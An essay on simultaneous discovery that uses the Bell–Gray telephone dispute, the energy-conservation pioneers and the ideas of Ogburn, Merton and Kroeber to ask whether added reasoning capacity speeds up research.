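# Simultaneous Discovery, Cultural Lag, and Whether Intelligence Alone Speeds Up Research

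## What simultaneous discovery is and what it might tell us about research

Simultaneous discovery, also called multiple discovery, happens when two or more people independently make the same scientific discovery or invention at about the same time. The telephone is one of the best-known examples. Historians and sociologists have long used such cases as evidence in arguing over whether the pace of research depends on the problems a society cares about, the knowledge it has built up, or the talent of individual researchers.

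On 14 February 1876, a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell, a Boston elocution teacher, filed a patent application for the telephone in Washington. Elisha Gray, co-founder of a telegraph equipment company, filed a caveat at the same office that day, a notice that he planned to apply for a patent. A caveat carried no exclusive rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Telephone and the Telephone Network*, so the Patent Office examined Bell's application but not Gray's caveat. It granted Bell the patent on 7 March, three days before he first sent speech over a wire.

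Bell's patent and Gray's caveat both proposed to keep the circuit closed and vary the strength of the current with the voice. Inventors in the 1860s and early 1870s had tried to send sound by letting a vibrating membrane open and close a circuit, much as a telegraph key does. Beauchamp (2010) explains in *Who Invented the Telephone?* that these on-off pulses carried a note's pitch but not its loudness or timbre, so they could transmit music of a sort but not speech. In *Gray Caveat*, Gray described a diaphragm with a metal rod that dipped into a vessel of water. The speaker's voice moved the rod, which changed the resistance in the circuit and therefore the current. Bell's main apparatus, in the patent text that the U.S. Supreme Court reprinted in 1888, was a piece of steel that induced a varying current by vibrating beside an electromagnet, though he also mentioned a wire moving in mercury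 or another liquid.

Bell and Gray both came to the telephone through work on the telegraph. Telegraph companies had more traffic than their wires could carry, and Bell, Gray and Thomas Edison were all trying to build telegraphs with higher capacity. The historian Josh Levy, in the Library of Congress' *Inventing Telephones at the Centennial*, calls the telephone of 1876 a side project, less urgent than the telegraph work. Bell's patent application supports this. It is titled "Improvement in Telegraphy", the first advantage it lists is a larger number of simultaneous signals, and only its fifth and last claim concerns the voice. The shared filing date is partly luck, since Bell wrote up his idea over the autumn and winter and filed it after some delay, according to Invention and Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy*. If the two had filed a few months apart, the case would be less famous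 but would tell us just as much about simultaneous discovery.

### What counts as a multiple

A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton used the word broadly in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), including cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeats what someone else found years before. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many findings that nobody knew of when he died, and other scientists later rediscovered them, according to the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Such a late repetition shows that more than one person could make the discovery, but it is weak evidence about timing, because Cavendish already had everything he needed years earlier. Two discoveries within a few months of each other are better evidence, because they suggest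 that something had recently changed for both discoverers.

A singleton is a discovery that, so far as anyone knows, only one person or group made. Other researchers may have been working toward the same result but dropped the work, leaving no trace of it, when they saw a rival's result in print. Merton even argued that all discoveries are multiples in principle.

Independence means that neither discoverer took the result, or a decisive part of it, from the other. Independent discoverers can still know of each other. Bell and Gray knew of each other as rivals, and in August 1875 Bell warned his backer Gardiner Hubbard that it might be unwise to let Gray learn anything about the telephone idea. Independent discoverers can also draw on the same source. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population with prompting the theory of natural selection.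 Their theories still count as a multiple, and an explanation of multiples should identify such shared sources.

The courts had to consider whether Bell and Gray had worked independently. Bell's opponents charged that his lawyers dishonestly learned what Gray's caveat contained within days of the filing, and then slipped the passage about liquids into Bell's application. The U.S. Supreme Court found the charge unproven, though Beauchamp lists three books published since 2000 that have kept the controversy going. Bell's counsel told the Court that the accusers accepted that the original application already described a telephone that worked by magnetic induction. So even if the accusers were right, Bell and Gray had arrived separately at the electrical transmission of speech, and the theft would have concerned only one way of doing it.

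Whether Bell and Gray invented the same thing depends on how the invention is described. Bell wanted to defend the first four claims of his patent, which cover the varying current. His lawyer, Chauncey Smith, insisted on the fifth, which covers the sending of speech, and the two quarrelled over it on the eve of the first trial. American courts followed Smith and read the claim so broadly that it covered every form of telephone, while Britain's leading electrical journal dismissed this reading as preposterous. Bell and Gray made a multiple if the invention is "sending speech by a varying current", but two singletons if it is a particular transmitter, since one man designed a magnetic device and the other a liquid one. Anyone who counts multiples has to choose a description for every case, and looser descriptions produce more multiples.

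### What a discovery needs

A discovery needs a question that people are asking, the knowledge and instruments to answer it, and the reasoning that connects them. For the telephone, the question grew out of crowded telegraph lines. The knowledge and instruments included batteries, electromagnets and the fact, long known by the time Bell mentioned it in his patent, that a moving magnet induces a current in a nearby coil. The reasoning was that an electric current could be given the same shape as a sound wave.

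The sociologist William Ogburn used a similar division in the 1920s, when he and Dorothy Thomas published a list of some 150 simultaneous discoveries. Otis Dudley Duncan, in the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, writes that Ogburn weighed mental ability, demand and the accumulated stock of earlier inventions. Ogburn treated ability as nearly constant and gave the most weight to the stock of inventions.

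Nobody can make a discovery until all its requirements are in place, so the last requirement to arrive determines when the discovery is made. Explanations of simultaneous discoveries differ on which requirement usually arrives last.

The accumulation explanation attributes multiples to accumulated knowledge. They occur because the last fact or piece of equipment that a discovery needs has become available to many people, and several of them use it. According to this explanation, the telephone followed from the tone-sending telegraphs of the previous two years. Gray's caveat is consistent with this, since it describes his invention as a modification of the principle in patents he had received in July 1875.

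According to the ability explanation, the timing of major discoveries depends mainly on the reasoning of exceptionally talented individuals. A question and the means of answering it may both be available for years before such a person appears. The telephone offers this view some support. Descriptions of Philipp Reis's attempts to send sound by wire had been in print in Germany since the early 1860s, yet for more than a decade inventors kept interrupting the current when they needed to vary it. Rare talent does not so easily explain why Gray and Bell both realized this in the same winter, though two gifted people may well have been working on the same problem.

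The cultural-lag explanation is the hypothesis that multiples occur because culture raises a question before science can answer it, so many people seek the same answer and several find it. No founding text sets it out, and different authors have argued for different parts of it. On this view, the last thing to arrive before the discovery is a version of the question that scientists can work on. People may share a concern for a long time without knowing what would count as an answer. Once somebody turns the concern into a definite problem, everyone who already felt it can start on the solution immediately. In *Why Your Best Ideas Aren't Original*, Epstein and Thompson (2026) similarly call question-framing the great bottleneck of progress. They credit Malthus, whose forecast of inevitable famine was wrong, with stating a problem so clearly that Darwin and Wallace could each solve a version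 of it.

The cultural-lag and accumulation explanations can be hard to tell apart. Suppose many people had long wanted to answer a question, but science lacked the necessary instrument. The instrument was then the last requirement to be met, as the accumulation explanation holds, and the cultural-lag explanation adds only why so many people were waiting for it. Showing that people had asked a question for decades is therefore not enough to establish that culture determined when it was answered. One also has to know what changed shortly before the discovery.

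"Culture" here means the shared concerns, concepts, practices and problems that lie outside the technical literature. One such concern was the telegraph companies' shortage of capacity. Malthus's picture of a struggle for food was a concept that naturalists could borrow from political economy. Animal breeders had a practice of watching for chance variations, which they called "sports", before any theory explained them. The boundary between culture and the technical literature is not sharp. Merton distinguished between problems that come from social needs and problems that come from developments within a science, and allowed that both may act together. In the telegraph case, the need for capacity was commercial, but keeping several signals apart on one wire was an engineering problem.

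### Ogburn's cultural lag

The established meaning of "cultural lag" comes from Ogburn (1922) and differs from the one used in this report. *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* argued that material conditions often change before the customs, laws and institutions suited to them. Ogburn's leading example was American forestry. While trees were plentiful and people few, settlers cleared land freely and did little harm. Population and industry then grew, and by Ogburn's reckoning the country needed an extensive conservation policy by about 1875 but did not get one until the first years of the twentieth century. He put the lag at a quarter of a century or more and blamed it for avoidable losses of timber and soil. He thought a society with enough foresight could in principle adapt its rules in time, so he did not present the pattern as a universal law.

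Ogburn's thesis is that institutions lag behind technology, whereas the cultural-lag explanation of multiples is that science lags behind the wider culture. Both could be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a legislature's slow response to a new technology is not evidence of whether the public was asking about heredity before biologists could explain it.

The meaning of "culture" also shifts. Ogburn took the word from anthropology, where it covers everything that people inherit socially, including tools, buildings and science. Science is part of culture in that sense, so it could hardly lag behind it. Ogburn also explained multiples by accumulation. He thought inventions come when the stock of earlier inventions is adequate, and he used the frequency of multiples as evidence.

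### What extra reasoning could change

Reasoning capacity is the amount and quality of thinking that people or machines can apply to research. It grows when a country trains more scientists, when better methods let each scientist think more effectively, and when computers take over part of the thinking. Whether this speeds up discovery depends on what else research lacks.

A bottleneck is an input that limits the pace of research however much the other inputs grow. A laboratory that must wait six months for each batch of specimens gains little from hiring a second theorist. Adding thinkers may also lead to duplication, which is research effort that yields no extra progress because others find the same result. A multiple normally involves some duplication, but usually less than the number of discoverers suggests. Beauchamp quotes Justice Joseph Bradley of the Supreme Court, who remarked that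 many minds seek almost every invention and develop it in different forms. Gray's liquid transmitter, for example, was a different device from Bell's magnetic one, so the two designs together added more knowledge than either would have alone.

Suppose the United States had had many more electricians as able as Bell in 1876. If the question or the apparatus behind the telephone had only just appeared, they would have brought the invention forward by a few months at best, and most of their work would have repeated what Bell and Gray were about to do anyway. But if everything except the idea of a varying current had been in place since Reis, the same electricians, working in 1862, might have invented the telephone more than a decade earlier.

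The same two possibilities exist for research as a whole. Adding more reasoning could speed discovery a great deal if reasoning is often the last ingredient to arrive, but may speed it little if it seldom is. A multiple by itself can't settle which is true, because it shows that at least two people could supply the reasoning at a given date, but not how long the question and the knowledge had already been available.

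The three requirements also overlap, because people use reasoning to design instruments and frame questions. Epstein and Thompson quote Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, as saying that it is harder to come up with a really good conjecture than to solve one. If he is right, and machines can learn to make such conjectures, a shortage of good questions is a reason to want more reasoning capacity. If good questions instead come from concerns that take a generation to spread through a society, researchers will have to wait for them even with the extra capacity.

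## The view that culture poses the question before science can answer it

According to the cultural-lag explanation, simultaneous discoveries begin outside the technical literature. A change in people's work, beliefs or worries makes them wonder about something they used to take for granted. The same question spreads to people who have never met, and science cannot yet answer it. Many of them start looking for the same answer, so several find it at about the same time.

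The parts of this sequence come from different authors. Merton argued that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and many investigators have turned to the same problem, and he thought that social needs could turn them to it. Epstein and Thompson stressed the importance of a clearly stated question. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* comes closest to the full explanation, since it suggests that some simultaneous discoveries grow out of the culture of their time. The article contrasts these with the search for a Covid-19 vaccine, which more than 150 teams joined. The obvious urgency of the pandemic explains why so many teams worked on a vaccine, but it is harder to show that vaguer concerns can also draw many researchers to the same problem.

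This claim would explain why several researchers choose the same question. At any moment they could answer many more questions than they have time for, so the state of knowledge does not by itself explain the choice, but a shared concern would. A shared concern would also explain why the discoverers sometimes come from unrelated occupations. If the last missing piece is a specialist's finding or instrument, the people who use it should mostly be specialists. But in the 1840s a ship's doctor, a brewer's son and a young engineer, from three countries, came to similar conclusions about heat and work, so it is natural to look for something outside physics that they had in common.

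### Kuhn's twelve pioneers

The three men were Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule and Ludvig Colding, and each had arrived at a version of energy conservation. This is the principle that energy can change form, for instance from motion to heat, while its total amount stays the same. In 1959 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn asked why so much of what the principle required lay "so close to the surface of scientific consciousness" between 1830 and 1850 (quoted in Kragh 2009, *Conservation and controversy*).

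Kuhn named twelve "pioneers" who had worked out all or part of the principle of energy conservation, and he sorted them by how much each had worked out. Kipnis (2014) reproduces the passage in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*.

| Pioneers | When | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding, Hermann von Helmholtz | 1842 to 1847 | A general principle, with numerical applications |
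| Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann, Gustave Hirn | Before 1832 to 1854 | The claim that heat and mechanical work convert into each other, with a figure for the rate |
| Karl Friedrich Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday, Justus von Liebig | 1837 to 1844 | The claim that a single "force" takes electrical, thermal and other forms and never comes into being or perishes, without a way to measure it |

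Mayer, a German physician, got the idea from an observation he made while serving on a ship to the Dutch East Indies, according to Skulls in the Stars' *History of the Conservation of Energy* (2018). The blood in his patients' veins looked redder than it did in Europe. He took this to mean that the body burns less food to keep warm in a hot climate, and he went on to ask how the heat and work a body produces relate to what it burns. He later used French experiments on gases to deduce the rate at which work turns into heat, according to the University of Virginia's *The Discovery of Energy Conservation*.

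Joule's family brewed beer in industrial Manchester, and he began by building electric motors. Bowler and Morus (2020) explain in *The Conservation of Energy* that he wanted to know the motors' "duty", a term steam engineers used for the work an engine did with its fuel. Joule's fuel was the zinc in his batteries. He then studied the general relation between heat and work. In the experiment he reported in 1845, falling weights turned a paddle wheel in water, and the water grew warmer. By his figures, a weight of 890 pounds had to fall one foot to heat a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit.

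By his own account, Colding, a Danish engineering student, started from the religious belief that the forces of nature expressed God's essence and therefore could not perish. In 1840 he took this idea to his teacher, the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, who received it coolly and told him to measure the heat that friction produces. Colding did so, and in 1843 he reported that the heat was strictly proportional to the work done. His report was not published until 1856, and then only in Danish.

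Helmholtz, a physicist and medical doctor, derived the principle mathematically. In 1847 he showed that it follows from either of two assumptions, as Katzir (2019) explains in *Employment Before Formulation*. One is that everything in physics comes down to attractions and repulsions between bodies along the line that joins them. The other is that mechanical work cannot come from nothing.

Carnot, a French engineer, published a theory of the steam engine in 1824. He claimed that an engine carries heat from a hot place to a cold one without using it up, much as a mill lets water fall from a higher level to a lower one. He later changed his mind and calculated a conversion rate close to Mayer's, but this work became public only in 1878. Kuhn still counted him as a pioneer, and Kipnis objects that Kuhn ignored whether pioneers had any influence. Kuhn's choice seems right for a study of multiples,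 because Carnot's notes are evidence of what somebody could work out by 1832, whether or not anybody read them. But they also make it harder to argue that the decisive change came around 1840.

### What Kuhn thought had changed

Kuhn explained the timing by three factors: the availability of conversion processes, the concern with engines, and *Naturphilosophie*.

Conversion processes, which use one natural power to produce another, are a technical factor because they are laboratory findings. Experimenters found many of them in the first decades of the nineteenth century. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 seemed to turn chemical action into electricity, Ørsted found in 1820 that an electric current moves a magnetized needle, and Thomas Seebeck then produced a current by heating a junction of two metals. In the 1840s Grove demonstrated a chain of conversions at the London Institution. He let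 light fall on a photographic plate in a box of water, causing a chemical change that produced a current, which moved a needle and heated a metal coil.

The concern with engines is mainly cultural. Industry, inventors and governments all wanted as much work as possible from as little fuel as possible. Carnot hoped that better engines would serve humankind, at a time when steam was driving the expansion of France's rival, Britain. In 1849 the US Congress gave the electrician Charles Grafton Page twenty thousand dollars to build an electromagnetic locomotive. But engineers also made a technical contribution. They already measured what an engine did by the weight it could lift, and Joule adopted both this measure and their concern with engines.

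*Naturphilosophie* is the most purely cultural of the three. It was a Romantic philosophy popular in German-speaking countries around 1800. Its followers saw nature as a single living whole and its various powers as expressions of one underlying cause. Kuhn suggested that it prepared scientists to believe in a single, indestructible force.

Historical research has weakened the case for two of the factors. Katzir reports that the historian P. M. Heimann found physicists discussing many conversion processes and their implications in the late eighteenth century. If so, these processes were not new enough to explain why the principle emerged in the 1840s. Closer study also found no link between *Naturphilosophie* and any important contributor. Kenneth Caneva, who wrote a book on Mayer, concluded that one can construct plausible routes from *Naturphilosophie* to energy conservation, but that they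 do not match what happened. Energy conservation is therefore a weak example for INSEAD Knowledge, which cited the popularity of *Naturphilosophie* and the large German-speaking share of the discoveries as signs that the idea came from the zeitgeist.

Most historians still accept the concern with engines as a factor in the discovery of energy conservation, which supports the cultural-lag explanation. Joule fits the proposed sequence well. Manufacturers had long wanted cheap power, the new electric motors gave him a reason to ask exactly how much work a given amount of fuel could do, and no existing theory gave the answer. But engines did not influence Helmholtz or inspire Colding, and Mayer's question came from physiology.

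Colding's case also points to a different kind of cultural influence. The cultural-lag explanation requires culture to supply a question that many people then try to answer. Colding got his answer from his religion, and Ørsted sent him to look for the evidence. If *Naturphilosophie* had mattered, it would have worked in the same way, by making people ready to believe in a single indestructible force. Such beliefs may well affect who makes a discovery and when, but they do not show that the public was waiting for a solution.

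Historians have not settled which factors mattered most. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history of science meeting in Edinburgh in July 2026, extends the list of pioneers from twelve to twenty and restores the growing number of known links between natural powers as a major factor. It gives equal weight to the spread of the view that heat is a motion of molecules. Physicists already knew that in a machine without friction, the total "living force" (mass times velocity squared) depends only on the positions of the parts. If heat is motion, the living force that friction appears to destroy has only passed to particles too small to see. Physicists who accepted this could extend the rule to heat. These factors are mostly technical, so they favour the accumulation explanation.

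### Whether the pioneers found the same thing

Kuhn himself doubted that the twelve had made the same discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes him as writing that what we see is "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". In Kuhn's view, the experimental and conceptual parts of the theory emerged quickly and in some disorder, and the theory followed shortly afterwards. This is why he called the twelve "pioneers" and avoided the word "discoverers". Measuring the heat that friction produces does not establish anything about electricity or magnetism, nor does declaring that all forces are one show that any quantity stays constant.

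Later critics went further. Katzir summarizes the historian Yehuda Elkana's argument that the pioneers were working on two different problems. One group, in England, wanted to know how efficiently one mechanical power converts into another. The other, mostly German, wanted to know where animals get their heat and whether anything in nature is conserved. If Elkana is right, there were two shared concerns, each with its own answer. Crosbie Smith, another historian, regards energy conservation as something that William Thomson and other physicists in northern Britain constructed afterwards, when they reorganized physics around energy. If so, the unity of the discovery is largely a product of hindsight.

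The vocabulary of the time partly supports the critics. Kipnis examined about 200 papers and books from the three decades after Mayer's and Joule's first publications. The most popular concept by far was the "mechanical equivalent of heat", the rate at which work and heat convert into each other. Authors seldom wrote of "energy" or its conservation. He concludes that the general principle of energy conservation grew out of the particular case of heat and work.

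Describing the discovery more narrowly therefore makes it a better example of multiple discovery. Carnot, Séguin, Mayer, Joule, Holtzmann and Hirn all gave a figure for the conversion between work and heat, as did Colding in 1847. This conversion is also the part of the principle most closely related to engines. The concern with engines may explain why several people looked for a conversion rate, even if it does not explain why some went on to claim that nothing in nature is ever lost.

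It is also uncertain how independent the pioneers were. Kuhn wrote that Mayer, Joule and Colding worked in complete ignorance of one another. According to *Kuhn Revisited*, nearly everyone on the longer list of twenty either had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, and Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had thought. Colding has the strongest claim to independence. Kragh reports that he did not know of Mayer's or Joule's work in 1843, and that he later complained that Copenhagen's libraries did not hold the *Philosophical Magazine*, a British scientific journal. For many of the others, some of the apparent influence of a common culture may have come from reading each other's work.

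### Discovery as movement through a cultural field

Kuhn had to judge cultural influence by reading what the pioneers wrote. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, October 2026) proposes measuring it with machine learning. The method relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words, images or publications. The numbers work like coordinates on a map with many dimensions. Items that occur in similar contexts lie close together, and distance stands for difference in meaning or use.

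The paper treats a whole culture as such a map, or "field", and each person's thinking as a path across it. People can most easily reach ideas one step away from what they already know. When many paths run close together, they tend to lead to the same places, so people who start from different points may make the same discovery. Guilbeault and colleagues illustrate this with Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, whose paths both lead to calculus through shared problems of logic, arithmetic and estimation. This sketch of the theory is not based on measurements of what the two men read or wrote.

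Guilbeault and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from a citation study. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) trained a neural network on citations between scientific papers. They used it to compare a paper's position among the works that came before it with its position among the works that followed. A large distance between the two means that the paper took research in a new direction, which they call disruption. Two papers are "twins" if they occupy nearly the same context in later research and seem to have disrupted the same area at the same time. Guilbeault and colleagues infer from such twins that breakthroughs are more the predictable result of many people being drawn to the same crowded area of research than the work of a lone genius.

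The twins are good evidence that discoveries converge, but they do not show that culture caused the convergence. The map consists of citations between scientific papers, so it leaves out the public concerns, philosophies and trades that the cultural-lag explanation is about. If a new instrument had allowed two laboratories to make the same discovery, their papers would look like twins too, as the accumulation explanation predicts.

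The word "predictable" also needs care, because the method identifies twins partly by how later papers cite them, which nobody can know when the twins appear. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn note that measuring a paper's impact at a given date requires retraining the model on the citations up to that date, which takes a lot of computing. Finding twins in the record is therefore different from forecasting them. Two papers can also be close on the map even if one team knew of the other's work.

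Guilbeault and colleagues also cite an experiment in which large groups of people invented categories for unfamiliar things. Separate groups ended up with very similar categories, even though individuals differed a good deal. Guilbeault and colleagues attribute this to weak mental preferences that people share, which grow stronger as many people communicate. This suggests that minds can converge without copying, but the common cause was human psychology and group size. The participants were not trying to answer a question that had troubled their society, and there was no fact about nature for them to find.

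The paper comes closer to testing the influence of culture when it uses the work of the historian Paul Forman. In 1971 Forman argued that German culture after the First World War was hostile to causality and determinism, and that this made physicists receptive to a quantum mechanics without strict causes. Guilbeault and colleagues turn his argument into a prediction. If one model is trained on the culture of a period, including its philosophy, art and politics, and another on a different culture with the same technical knowledge, the discoveries of the following years should lie closer to what the first model has learned.

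This is the right comparison because it holds knowledge fixed and changes only the culture. Nobody has made it yet, and the authors describe existing results as "down payments" on it. It would be hard to make, since few societies share the same physics but differ in everything else. Even a positive result would support Forman's claim more directly than the cultural-lag explanation, because Forman argued that German culture made a certain kind of answer acceptable, as religion did for Colding, not that the German public had been asking what goes on inside atoms.

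Guilbeault and colleagues accept that their approach, which maps existing ideas, is a poor guide to innovations that change the range of possible ideas. They also expect forecasts to become less reliable as AI systems begin to write and publish within the culture that researchers use AI to measure.

### Whether "culture" can fit any case

An obvious objection to the cultural-lag explanation is that "culture" can explain anything after the event. Almost every discovery has some popular concern in its background, and a historian who knows the result can choose the concern that fits. For example, the historian Donald Cardwell wrote that Colding reached his theory by thinking about steam engines, which is plausible for an engineer of the 1840s but, according to Kragh, quite wrong. Colding applied his theory to steam engines only in 1852, and no technology had inspired his early work.

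Kragh could correct Cardwell because Cardwell's claim was specific. Kuhn's claim about *Naturphilosophie* was also specific, and historians tested it against the pioneers' writings and rejected it. The objection has more force against the looser statement that an idea was "in the air" and against very broad definitions of culture. The field that Guilbeault and colleagues describe includes texts, images, practices and routines, and they explain the calculus partly by the concepts and tools available in the late seventeenth century. If tools and technical concepts count as culture, then every case of accumulated knowledge is also a case of cultural influence, and no evidence could separate the two explanations.

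Defenders of this explanation can answer the objection if they name the concern, distinguish it from the technical literature, and show from letters or notebooks that the discoverers shared it before they began work. They should also look for places where people had the same knowledge but not the same concern, and check whether the discovery came later there. By these standards, the concern with engines explains Joule's work well, Mayer's poorly, and Colding's not at all.

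Some multiples seem to have occurred without a shared culture. The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions that appear in formulas for adding up the squares, cubes or higher powers of the whole numbers. Takakazu Seki's account of them appeared in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713. Whitty cites a study of possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures that judged the discoveries to be independent. The dates are close partly by accident, because both works were published after their authors had died. But the two men made the same discovery in very different societies, and what they had in common was an interest in a mathematical problem.

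### Questions that science itself creates

Another objection, suggested by the Bernoulli numbers, is that many questions behind multiples come from within science, as Merton recognized. Whitty gives several examples from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann set out a strategy for proving the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out as numbers get larger. Two mathematicians completed separate proofs in 1896. In 2005 three mathematicians broke a stalemate of almost twenty years over how close together primes can be, and in 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently made major advances on the same problem. Public concern seems unlikely to have set the timing in either case.

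In another of Whitty's examples, Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem in 1979 about groups of permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Camille Jordan had published most of the theorem in a book in 1870, but mathematicians had overlooked it. The mathematician Peter Cameron suggests that nobody thought the result worth pursuing until a much larger project, the classification of the finite simple groups, made it useful. This supports one part of the cultural-lag explanation, since the knowledge needed for most of the theorem had existed for a century and two people found it once there was a reason to want it, although that reason came from other mathematicians.

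Mathematics may be unusually self-contained, but Whitty finds exceptions even there. In the 1950s, researchers in the United States and Czechoslovakia independently proved a theorem about the greatest flow a network can carry, which he finds unsurprising given the industrial and mathematical concerns of the time. In physics, internal and external influences are often hard to separate. *Kuhn Revisited* traces energy conservation partly to a technical dispute over how batteries work. Faraday argued that a battery cannot produce a current merely because two metals touch, since the current's work must come from an equivalent amount of chemical action. The paper also traces energy conservation to Liebig's confused criticism of the idea of a "vital force" in living things, which led both Mayer and Helmholtz to think about how organisms produce heat and do work.

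Even the concern with engines owed something to earlier science. Ørsted's discovery of 1820 and William Sturgeon's electromagnet of 1824 made electric motors possible. Bowler and Morus describe the excitement that followed in the 1830s and 1840s, when inventors hoped to send a ship from New York to Liverpool on a few barrels of chemicals and water. Joule belonged to the circle of electricians around Sturgeon, and he measured the duty of his motors to find out how good they were. A scientific discovery had created a public hope, and that hope led Joule to a question physics could not answer. The cultural-lag explanation accounts for the second step, but the first suggests that faster progress in science could lead people to ask some of these questions sooner.

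## The views that accumulated knowledge or exceptional ability sets the timing

Inventors could hope for cheap electric power only after Ørsted and Sturgeon had made electric motors possible. According to the accumulation explanation, discoveries usually come about this way, soon after the common stock of knowledge and equipment grows. Supporters of the ability explanation reply that this knowledge and equipment may go unused until someone talented enough to use it comes along.

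The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued in "The Superorganic" (1917) that accumulated knowledge sets the timing of discoveries. He called the history of inventions "one endless chain of parallel instances" and listed many of them in a passage that Ogburn quotes at length in *Social Change* (1922). Cailletet and Pictet, for example, liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877. In the "Convergence" chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly quotes Kroeber's conclusion that such cases offer a glimpse of "a great and inspiring inevitability" that rises above the accidents of personality. Kroeber's list also includes a weaker case, the two expeditions that reached the South Pole in one summer, which were racing for a goal that everyone already knew about.

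Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas put the question more directly in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), which lists 148 multiples, from the three-body problem in astronomy to the use of gasoline engines in automobiles. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

### Ogburn's argument from the stock of inventions

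Ogburn first distinguished inherited ability from ability acquired through training. In any population a few people have great inherited ability, a few have very little, and most are near the middle. Inventors come from the upper part of this range. The range may be the same in every century, so a century with more inventions doesn't necessarily have abler people.

He then argued that the range has changed little. Skeletons from the last ice age resemble those of modern people, and some of the skulls are larger. Geneticists had found that inherited changes are rare. One examined 16,637 fruit flies and found three mutations. Japan had transformed its way of life within a few decades, much too fast for its people to have changed biologically. Ogburn admitted that bones are poor evidence of mental ability and claimed only that nobody had proved any improvement since the ice age.

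The stock of inventions, by contrast, has grown enormously. People seldom lose an invention, and a larger stock gives them more to combine. Ogburn compared this growth to compound interest, though he expected it to be uneven, because a discovery such as steam power leads to many further inventions while most others lead to few. He concluded that the stock explains the growth in inventions, since a factor that hardly changes can't explain a large change. Multiples supported this conclusion, because they suggested that the state of the stock determines which invention comes next.

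Ogburn's argument also counts against the idea that demand sets the timing. He called the saying that necessity is the mother of invention a half-truth. People in earlier times needed a stable food supply and a way to keep babies alive more urgently than his contemporaries did, but that need did not produce the inventions. Merton's favourite example of a practical need was finding longitude at sea, which drew scientists to study the moon's motion. But the University of Turku points out that Newton could not treat the problem as he did until he had the theory of the *Principia*, and even then imprecise astronomical measurements held him back.

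The accumulation explanation has the same weakness as the cultural-lag explanation, because its supporters can always find a missing ingredient after the event. Ogburn saw the difficulty. The aeroplane needed a light, powerful engine, but he could not say why nobody had built one ten years earlier. He thought that people had probably invented the wheel only once, although rolling logs and domesticated animals existed in more than one place. He answered that a fuller account of the conditions would explain such cases, and that "chance" is a name for the conditions we don't know. He may have been right, but a supporter of the ability explanation could say that one of those unknown conditions was an exceptional inventor.

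### What a constant level of ability leaves open

Ogburn explicitly assumed a constant level of mental ability when he asked how far the stock of accumulated knowledge determines an invention. This is a reasonable way to explain the past if ability was constant, but it doesn't show what would happen if ability rose a great deal.

Suppose, for illustration, that the number of inventions each year equals the level of ability multiplied by the stock of existing inventions. If ability stays the same while the stock grows tenfold, the yearly number of inventions also grows tenfold, and a historian would rightly credit the stock. But doubling ability at any point would have doubled the rate of invention, and the difference would have widened every year as the extra inventions joined the stock. Suppose instead that every invention has to wait for some new material, and that plenty of people are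 always able to use it. Doubling ability would then change almost nothing. As long as ability is constant, the two cases can produce the same historical record.

Ogburn wrote that an improvement in the inherited ability of the race would lead to more inventions, and that a larger population might mean more applied mental ability. He also imagined sending modern Europeans back to the last ice age without their culture or knowledge, and said that one should hesitate to guess that culture would have grown any faster. But his evidence suggested that modern Europeans had no more inherited ability than the people they would replace, so the thought experiment does not test what a much abler population would do.

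The list of multiples cannot fill the gap either. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of anecdotes show only that several people can have the same idea at once. Ogburn and Thomas acknowledged difficulties in compiling theirs, such as deciding whether unequal contributions counted as the same discovery. They included the nebular hypothesis, about how the solar system formed, although Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail than Kant. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino and Harvey seemed to have contributed very different amounts.

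### Merton on discoveries that others would have made

Another objection to a list of multiples is that many discoveries are not on it. Ogburn thought that inventions made only once prove little, because nobody has any reason to reinvent something that is already widely known. Merton went further in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), arguing that all discoveries are multiples in principle, including those that look like singletons. He thought that singletons, rather than multiples, need a special explanation, and he explained them by saying that somebody had forestalled the other discoverers by publishing first.

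Direct evidence of this is scarce, but *Convergence* quotes one example. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote in 1949 that after starting on a set of questions, he saw that several other authors were following the same line and turned to something else. If only one other author had been following it, historians would probably have recorded a singleton.

Merton also used scientists' behaviour as evidence. In his 1963 paper, he described how they keep early work secret, fight over who was first and publish prematurely to establish a claim. In one sample of leading American scientists, rivalry ranked second to personal curiosity as a motive for work. He also noticed that biographies that call a scientist indifferent to priority often describe a priority dispute later on. Harvey Cushing described the surgeon William Halsted this way, but about twenty pages later included a letter in which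 Halsted claimed to have anticipated another man's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. Scientists would have little reason to act like this if they believed nobody else could make their discoveries.

The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments, and survey evidence indicates that the fear is realistic. *Convergence* reports that when the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,718 American academic scientists in 1974, 62 per cent believed that someone had anticipated their work at least once. This is good evidence that many researchers have rivals close to the same results.

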